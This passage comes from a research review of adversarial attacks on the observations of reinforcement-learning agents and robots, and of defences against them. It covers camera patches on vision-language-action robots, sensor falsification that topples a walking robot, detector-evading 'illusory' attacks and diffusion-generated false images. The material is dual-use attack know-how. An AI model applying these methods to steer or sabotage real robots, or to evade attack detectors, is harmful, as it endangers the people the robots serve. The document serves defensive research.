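| Puthumanaillam and colleagues, altered instruction | Simulated, nine models | 84% to 98% | 84% to 98% |

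Patches can make some models fail every time, but no patch in these tests achieved the attacker's goal that reliably. The rates come from different models and tasks, so the differences between them mean little. The TRAP experiments give the best direct evidence that patches achieve the attacker's goal less often than they disrupt the robot. In the real-world trials, the patch changed the robot's plan 87% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal 33% of the time.

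The gap isn't inevitable, since changing a few letters in the instruction was enough to make the models do the attacker's task. Getting them to do it through the camera is harder, at least with the patches tested so far, because the false image conflicts with an instruction that still names the user's task.

### A walking robot trained by reinforcement learning

The physical attacks described so far targeted models that had learned from demonstrations. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead attacked controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to make the four-legged robot ANYmal walk. One of these controllers had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in real underground environments.

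The attacker is a second network, trained with PPO to make the robot fall or hit the ground with its body. It loses reward for every step the robot stays up. Shi and colleagues chose this goal over minimising the victim's reward because a walking robot earns much of its reward by keeping to the right speed, so an attacker could reduce that reward considerably without causing a fall.

They also kept the attack realistic. The joint sensors on modern robots are very accurate, so the attacker falsified only the estimate of the body's orientation and the speed and direction commands. An early version of the attack jumped between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do, so they added a penalty that made the falsified values change smoothly. The attacker could also push the robot in simulation, but not in the tests on the real machine.

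The attack destabilised even the competition controller on flat ground. This is good evidence that false readings can bring down a real robot trained by reinforcement learning, but the attacker didn't choose where or how it would fall. The only physical evidence that an attacker can make a robot reach a chosen goal comes from the VLA models.

### Field evidence and what simulation leaves out

A limited search found no documented observation attacks on deployed deep reinforcement-learning controllers. Such an attack could have gone unrecognised, since a false reading can look like an ordinary sensor fault. It would also be hard to carry out. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that a real-world attacker usually can't edit an agent's input directly and can only change what the agent sees by acting in the same environment.

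An attacker using a printed patch doesn't need to edit the input, but the camera won't see the exact pattern the attacker computed. Its shape in the image depends on the viewing angle, and its colours depend on the printer, the lighting and the camera. The TRAP and TRACO experiments allowed for this by modelling how a flat pattern appears from the camera's position and how printing changes its colours. An attacker who can't measure these effects in advance would probably do worse than the 33% and 53% in the table.

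Delay is a greater problem for attacks that react to the robot. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* requires a successful attack to run in real time and assumes that the attacker can't return the environment to an earlier state. The SO-100 arm runs at 30 control steps per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each step. The enchanting attack makes 10,000 forecasts per plan, so it would have to run extremely fast to keep up. A printed patch needs no computation during the attack, but it can't respond when the robot strays from the intended path. Attackers in the physical world may therefore have to give up the closed-loop control that worked well in simulated games.

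Robots also combine information from several sensors, and a false camera image may conflict with the other readings. Huang, Zhu and colleagues built a patch for a version of InstructVLA that doesn't take the robot's own state as input, and the patch achieved the attacker's goal in 33% of runs. The same patch succeeded in 9% of runs on a version that does use the robot's state. Ye and colleagues saw at most 12% in a similar test, although their second version also lacked the written plan.

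These low rates measure how well a patch transfers to a different model, and an attacker who built the patch for the second version might do better. Kalra and colleagues made policies fail by falsifying only the images, even though the policies also received correct sensor readings of the robot's own state.

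## Experiments on agents trained or equipped to resist

A defender has to decide what to protect. Most defences protect the agent's own reward. Yamabe and colleagues propose a broader aim, which is to limit the most that an attacker can gain:

max over ν of [J(π∘ν) − J(π)],

where J counts a reward of the attacker's choosing. An untargeted attacker's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed, so the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss, which a defender can measure and train against. A targeted attacker's reward could be almost anything, and the defender doesn't know it. Limiting the gain for every possible reward would stop both kinds of attack, but limiting only the victim's loss may leave it open to steering.

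### Practising against an attacker

Adversarial training alternates between training an attacking network to lower the agent's reward and training the agent to earn reward despite the attack. One version, ATLA, uses the SA-RL attack.

ATLA works against the kind of attack used in its training. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) ran four reward-lowering attacks on simulated robots. An ordinary PPO agent controlling the four-legged Ant scored at most 558 under attack. An ATLA agent scored at least 3,765 under the same attacks and 5,313 without an attack.

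Yamabe and colleagues tested whether such protection carries over to targeted attacks. They used the ten Meta-World tasks from their Behaviour Imitation Attack, in which the attacker tries to make a robot arm do the opposite of what it has learned. The table gives the attacker's reward from the most successful of six attacks, so lower numbers mean a better defence. The last two columns give the smoothed agents' rewards on their own tasks when not attacked.

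| Imposed task | No defence | Adversarial training (ATLA) | Uniform smoothing | Time-discounted smoothing | Own task, uniform | Own task, time-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 | 4,367 | 4,412 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 272 | 254 | 4,092 | 4,383 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 | 2,156 | 4,237 |
| Open drawer | 1,556 | 1,158 | 403 | 378 | 4,161 | 4,802 |
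| Close tap | 3,409 | 4,108 | 1,559 | 1,789 | 4,304 | 4,740 |
| Open tap | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 | 4,380 | 4,630 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 1,888 | 1,928 | 3,226 | 4,321 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 10 | 7 | 4,094 | 4,468 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 478 | 487 | 2,299 | 2,769 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 | 2,017 | 3,680 |

Adversarial training left the attacker with more than 90% of the original reward in seven of the ten tasks. An agent that had learned to open a window could still be made to close it, earning the attacker a reward of 4,270, and the full results list another attack on the same agent that earned 4,378. Adversarial training made both tap tasks easier to impose. It helped in some tasks, most of all in handle-pulling, where the attacker's reward fell from 4,268 to 532.

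A likely reason is that the attacker used in training succeeds if the agent fails in any way. It can stop an arm from opening a window just by making the arm miss the handle. The agent learns to cope with that, but may never train against an attacker that guides the arm to the other side of the handle and makes it push. Adversarial training also rewards the agent for recovering from false observations, which doesn't require it to react to them any less, so its action sets can stay large.

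Training on regret, the gap between the agent's rewards with and without an attack, has the same weakness. One agent that Yamabe and colleagues trained this way still closed the window under attack, with a score of 4,261. Another opened the tap with a score of 4,254, compared with 3,031 for the undefended agent.

### Making the agent react less

Policy smoothing reduces the reactions themselves. For each state that the agent visits in training, the algorithm looks for the false observation that would change the agent's action probabilities most, and adds a penalty for that change:

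λ · max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)).

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the algorithm uses an upper bound on it. The penalty discourages reactions to false observations whatever the attacker's goal, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reward.

Smoothing reduced the attacker's reward for closing the window to 485 under the best attack, only slightly more than the 478 from random noise against the same agent. Smoothing took 3.8 hours of computing time for this agent, compared with 7.8 hours for adversarial training.

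Smoothing also works against untargeted attacks. In a separate test on simulated robots, Yamabe and colleagues imposed a policy trained to minimise the victim's reward. Under the worst attack, an undefended Ant scored 850 and one with smoothing scored 3,318. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 160 and 2,826. Of the defences they tried, smoothing has the best evidence of protecting against both targeted and untargeted attacks.

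But an agent that reacts less may also do its own job less well. The agent trained to open a drawer scored 4,714 on that task without a defence and 2,156 with uniform smoothing. With smoothing, no attack scored more than 4 points for closing the drawer, whereas even random noise scored 1,069 against the undefended agent. The smoothed arm may therefore have stopped doing much near the drawer.

### Smoothing that fades with time

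Yamabe and colleagues tried to reduce this drop in performance by multiplying the penalty at step t by γᵗ, which gives early steps the most weight, as in their Theorem 6.1. Averaged over the ten tasks, the resulting agents earned 28.2% more reward on their own tasks than agents smoothed equally at every step, and in most tasks they resisted attacks about equally well.

The average depends heavily on two tasks, drawer-closing and door-unlocking, where the attacked agents gained 96.5% and 82.5%. The median gain was about 13%. In the drawer task, the agent kept its performance, but the defence did not protect it from the attack. The attacker's reward for closing the drawer was 4,860, slightly more than with no defence. Without that task, the average gain is 20.6%.

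Uniform smoothing failed to solve the drawer problem at λ = 0.1, where the attacker still earned 4,809, but worked at λ = 0.2, where the attacker earned 5. The time-discounted version failed at every strength from 0.03 to 0.5, possibly because its penalty fades over time. If γ is 0.99, a penalty that starts at 0.3 falls below 0.1 after about 110 steps, and one that starts at 0.5 does so after about 160. From then on, the agent gets less smoothing than it did under the uniform penalty that failed. An attacker who wants the drawer closed at the end can wait until then. Yamabe and colleagues don't report when the arm closed the drawer, so this explanation is a guess.

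For pressing the handle, the paper gives 1,928 as the result of the best attack on the time-discounted agent, but its full results list 4,067 for SA-RL. Unless that entry is a misprint, the defence barely worked on this task either.

Smoothing also only partly protects against attacks that raise the victim's reward. With time-discounted smoothing, attackers could still make the deliberately slow Hopper described earlier run much faster than its designer intended, raising its score from 1,310 to 2,190. Without the defense, they raised it to 3,198.

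### Detecting and repairing false observations

Xiong and colleagues left the trained policy unchanged and filtered its input instead. Their defence has two networks, both of which process the sequence of observations so far:

- A detector learns to reproduce normal observations. If any number in its output differs from the input by more than a threshold, it reports an attack.
- A denoiser learns to turn falsified observations back into true ones. It takes over only when the detector reports an attack.

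The denoiser is trained on examples of falsified observations. Xiong and colleagues produced these by perturbing recordings of normal runs, so training did not require robots to fall. Without an attack, the defended agents kept at least 91% of their usual reward.

One of the four attacks in their tests is called an "enchanting attack", but its planner searches for actions that make the victim perform poorly, and the attacker doesn't choose a destination. The results therefore measure protection against an untargeted attack that uses action-targeted perturbations. The defence raised an Ant agent's score under this attack from 196 to 5,497, but a Walker2d agent's only from 1,582 to 1,741.

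These attackers didn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues then adapted each attack to fool both the policy and the denoiser without triggering the detector. The adapted enchanting attack changed the defended agents' rewards by between −22% and +20%. The largest drop under any adapted attack was 28%, for an Ant agent whose reward would still have been about four times as high as without the defence.

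The increases are a reason for caution because an attacker can always go back to the old attack, so a well-optimised adaptive attack shouldn't leave the victim better off than the old attack did. Xiong and colleagues point out that the random elements in their networks make the attacker's search harder, so a better search might find more damaging perturbations.

In principle, a detector can identify false observations without information about the attacker's goal, so it might also stop a targeted attack. These experiments don't test that, or what happens when an attacker accepts a weaker attack to make the false observations look normal.

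### Attacks that leave the statistics unchanged

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, put that restriction into the definition of the attack. Their attacker minimises the victim's expected reward subject to

D_KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε.

Here ρ is the distribution of the victim's records without an attack, and ρ_ν is their distribution under attack. A record contains everything the victim sees and does in an episode. ε limits how detectable the attack is, not how far a false observation may be from the true one. An observation can be completely false as long as the records as a whole have nearly the same probabilities as they would without an attack. If ε is zero and the attacker still changes something, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, which no analysis of the victim's records can reveal.

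A one-step example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The victim earns an average reward of 1 by choosing the right action for the state it is in. An ordinary attacker always shows it the wrong state, which reduces the average to 0. But the rarer state then appears two-thirds of the time, so after about 20 episodes a victim that counted the states it saw would typically have 100-to-1 evidence of an attack.

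A perfect illusory attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the more common one. The victim then sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The victim's average reward falls to 1/6, so the attacker gives up only a sixth of the possible damage by staying undetectable.

In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues learned attacks with a small ε above zero. These were much harder for automatic detectors to spot than earlier attacks, and a small study suggested that the same was true for people.

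All of these attacks aim at low reward, but the same restriction would also limit a targeted attacker. The victim's records include its actions, so a perfect illusory attacker can only make the victim perform sequences of actions that it normally performs, and only as often as usual. If a self-driving car normally turns left at a certain crossing on 30% of its trips, it would still turn left on 30% of them under a perfect illusory attack. The attacker could influence which trips those are, though, and that may be enough if the attacker cares about only one trip.

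Such attacks can work only if the starting state, the environment or the policy involves some randomness. Otherwise there is only one normal record, and the attacker has to show the victim exactly that record, so the victim acts as usual.

### Changing what the picture shows

Smoothing and denoising usually assume that a false image lies close to the true one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They argue that many defences look strong because small pixel changes rarely alter what an image shows, such as whether a pedestrian is on the road.

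The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. The model learns to produce the next image from the previous images and actions. During the attack, two further signals guide each step. One steers the image towards making the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and the other keeps the image realistic.

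The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from what really happened, and might remove a pedestrian from an otherwise correct street scene. SHIFT-I continues from what the victim has already seen, so its false images can show a continuous sequence of events that differs from the real one. In one example, the victim sees a car that has already passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching it.

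The table shows average scores over ten runs, with an attack at every step. SA-DQN is a smoothed agent, and DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean up their observations. The last column comes from AirSim, a driving simulator.

| Agent and attack | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| SA-DQN, SHIFT-I | −20.8 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | −20.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
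| DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | −21.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| DMBP, SHIFT-O | −14.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| DMBP, SHIFT-I | −20.6 | 19.2 | 6.2 |

In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.5 points under the strongest conventional attack with a budget of 15/255 per pixel, and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I changed the agent's action at 51% of steps.

SHIFT-I did about as much damage in Pong when it attacked only a quarter of the steps. "A quarter" understates the interference, because the attacker also supplies generated images at the other steps to keep the false sequence consistent, so the victim never sees the true game.

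More smoothing can't solve this problem. A driving agent has to react to whether a pedestrian is there, so the defender can't train it to ignore the difference. If the attacker can use any realistic image, the action sets contain every action the victim would take in some ordinary scene.

Sun and colleagues use their method only to lower reward, but it could probably serve a targeted attack if the attacker replaced the signal that favours low Q-values with one that favours a chosen action. Whether this could lead a victim to a chosen place is untested. Keeping up a sequence of false images might be difficult, because as they drift from the true state, a single true image can reveal the deception. SHIFT-O's images stay closer to the true state, but the pedestrians in them vanish from one moment to the next.

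### Assuming the worst

An agent can also act on the assumption that its observations may be false. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a list M of all the states it could really be in, given what it has seen and done. After each observation it removes the states that are too far away to have produced it. After each action it works out where the remaining ones could lead. It then takes the action

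argmaxₐ min over m ∈ M ∩ B(ŝ) of Q(m, a),

the one with the best worst case. Suppose an agent could be in either of two places. Moving right is worth 8 in one and −10 in the other, while waiting is worth 3 in both. An ordinary agent that believes it is in the first place moves right, and a pessimistic one waits.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether the protection comes from training with this rule or from using it to act. They trained 500 sets of agents on a 5 × 5 grid with gold in one square and a bomb in another, then swapped the rules. An agent loses a point with each step, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

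| Training | Rule for acting | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest value | 7 | −612 |
| Pessimistic | Best worst case | −687 | −435 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | −15 | −690 |

Most of the protection came from how the agents chose actions. For agents trained pessimistically, choosing the action with the best worst case instead of acting normally improved the lowest score in 89.6% of cases. Acting normally would save these agents computation, but they would lose most of the protection.

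On this grid, however, the pessimistic agents scored lower without an attacker than ordinary agents did under attack. They usually had three or four squares to consider, at least one of which might be next to the bomb. About 70% of their unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit, so an attacker would have to do very little to keep them from the gold.

The rule did much better in two other environments. On a continuous version of the grid, it raised the average score under a search attack from −20.8 to 2.0 and lowered the unattacked score only from 4.1 to 3.7. In cart-pole, it raised the score under a similar attack from 300 to 459 out of 500 without lowering the unattacked score. However, each decision took about 34 times as long.

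Attackers do more damage when they know the agent's list of possible true states. On the small grid, the pessimistic agents averaged −159 against attackers who couldn't see the list and −435 against attackers who could. Venkatesh and colleagues also restrict attackers to false observations within the budget. An attack like SHIFT breaks that restriction, and the true state may then be missing from the list.

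The experiments covered only attacks that lower reward. The list of possible states could also hinder a targeted attacker, because false observations have to fit the agent's history. But the agent still chooses actions by its own reward, and does nothing to avoid behaviour that the attacker wants and that lowers its reward only slightly.

### What a guaranteed reward guarantees

Some defences come with a proof. A certified reward bound guarantees that the victim's expected reward stays above a number L under every attack within the budget:

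J_R(π∘ν) ≥ L for every allowed ν,

where R is the victim's own reward. One way to get such a bound is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts. A small falsification then changes the probabilities of what the agent sees only slightly, which limits how much its expected reward can fall.

The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, including targeted ones, but it limits only how much they reduce the reward. Suppose a delivery vehicle earns between 0 and 100 points per trip and is certified to average at least 90 under attack. If delivering to the wrong address earns 0 points, an attacker can cause that on at most 10% of trips. But if a trip past a certain shop still earns 95 points, an attacker could make the vehicle take that route every time without violating the guarantee.

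The sped-up Hopper is a more extreme case. The attack more than doubled the undefended agent's reward, so no lower bound on that reward could have ruled out the attack. Yamabe and colleagues designed time-discounted smoothing to defend against such attacks, but they note that it has no certificate.

If the certification method works for any reward, a defender who fears a particular outcome can also test for it by defining a second reward, which is −1 when the vehicle passes the shop and 0 otherwise. A lower bound of −0.05 on that reward would prove that no attack within the budget gets the vehicle there on more than 5% of trips. However, the defender has to guess the target. A certificate that no allowed observation changes the agent's action, like the one for the Pong agents described earlier, doesn't require a guess, but it has to hold in every state the agent visits.
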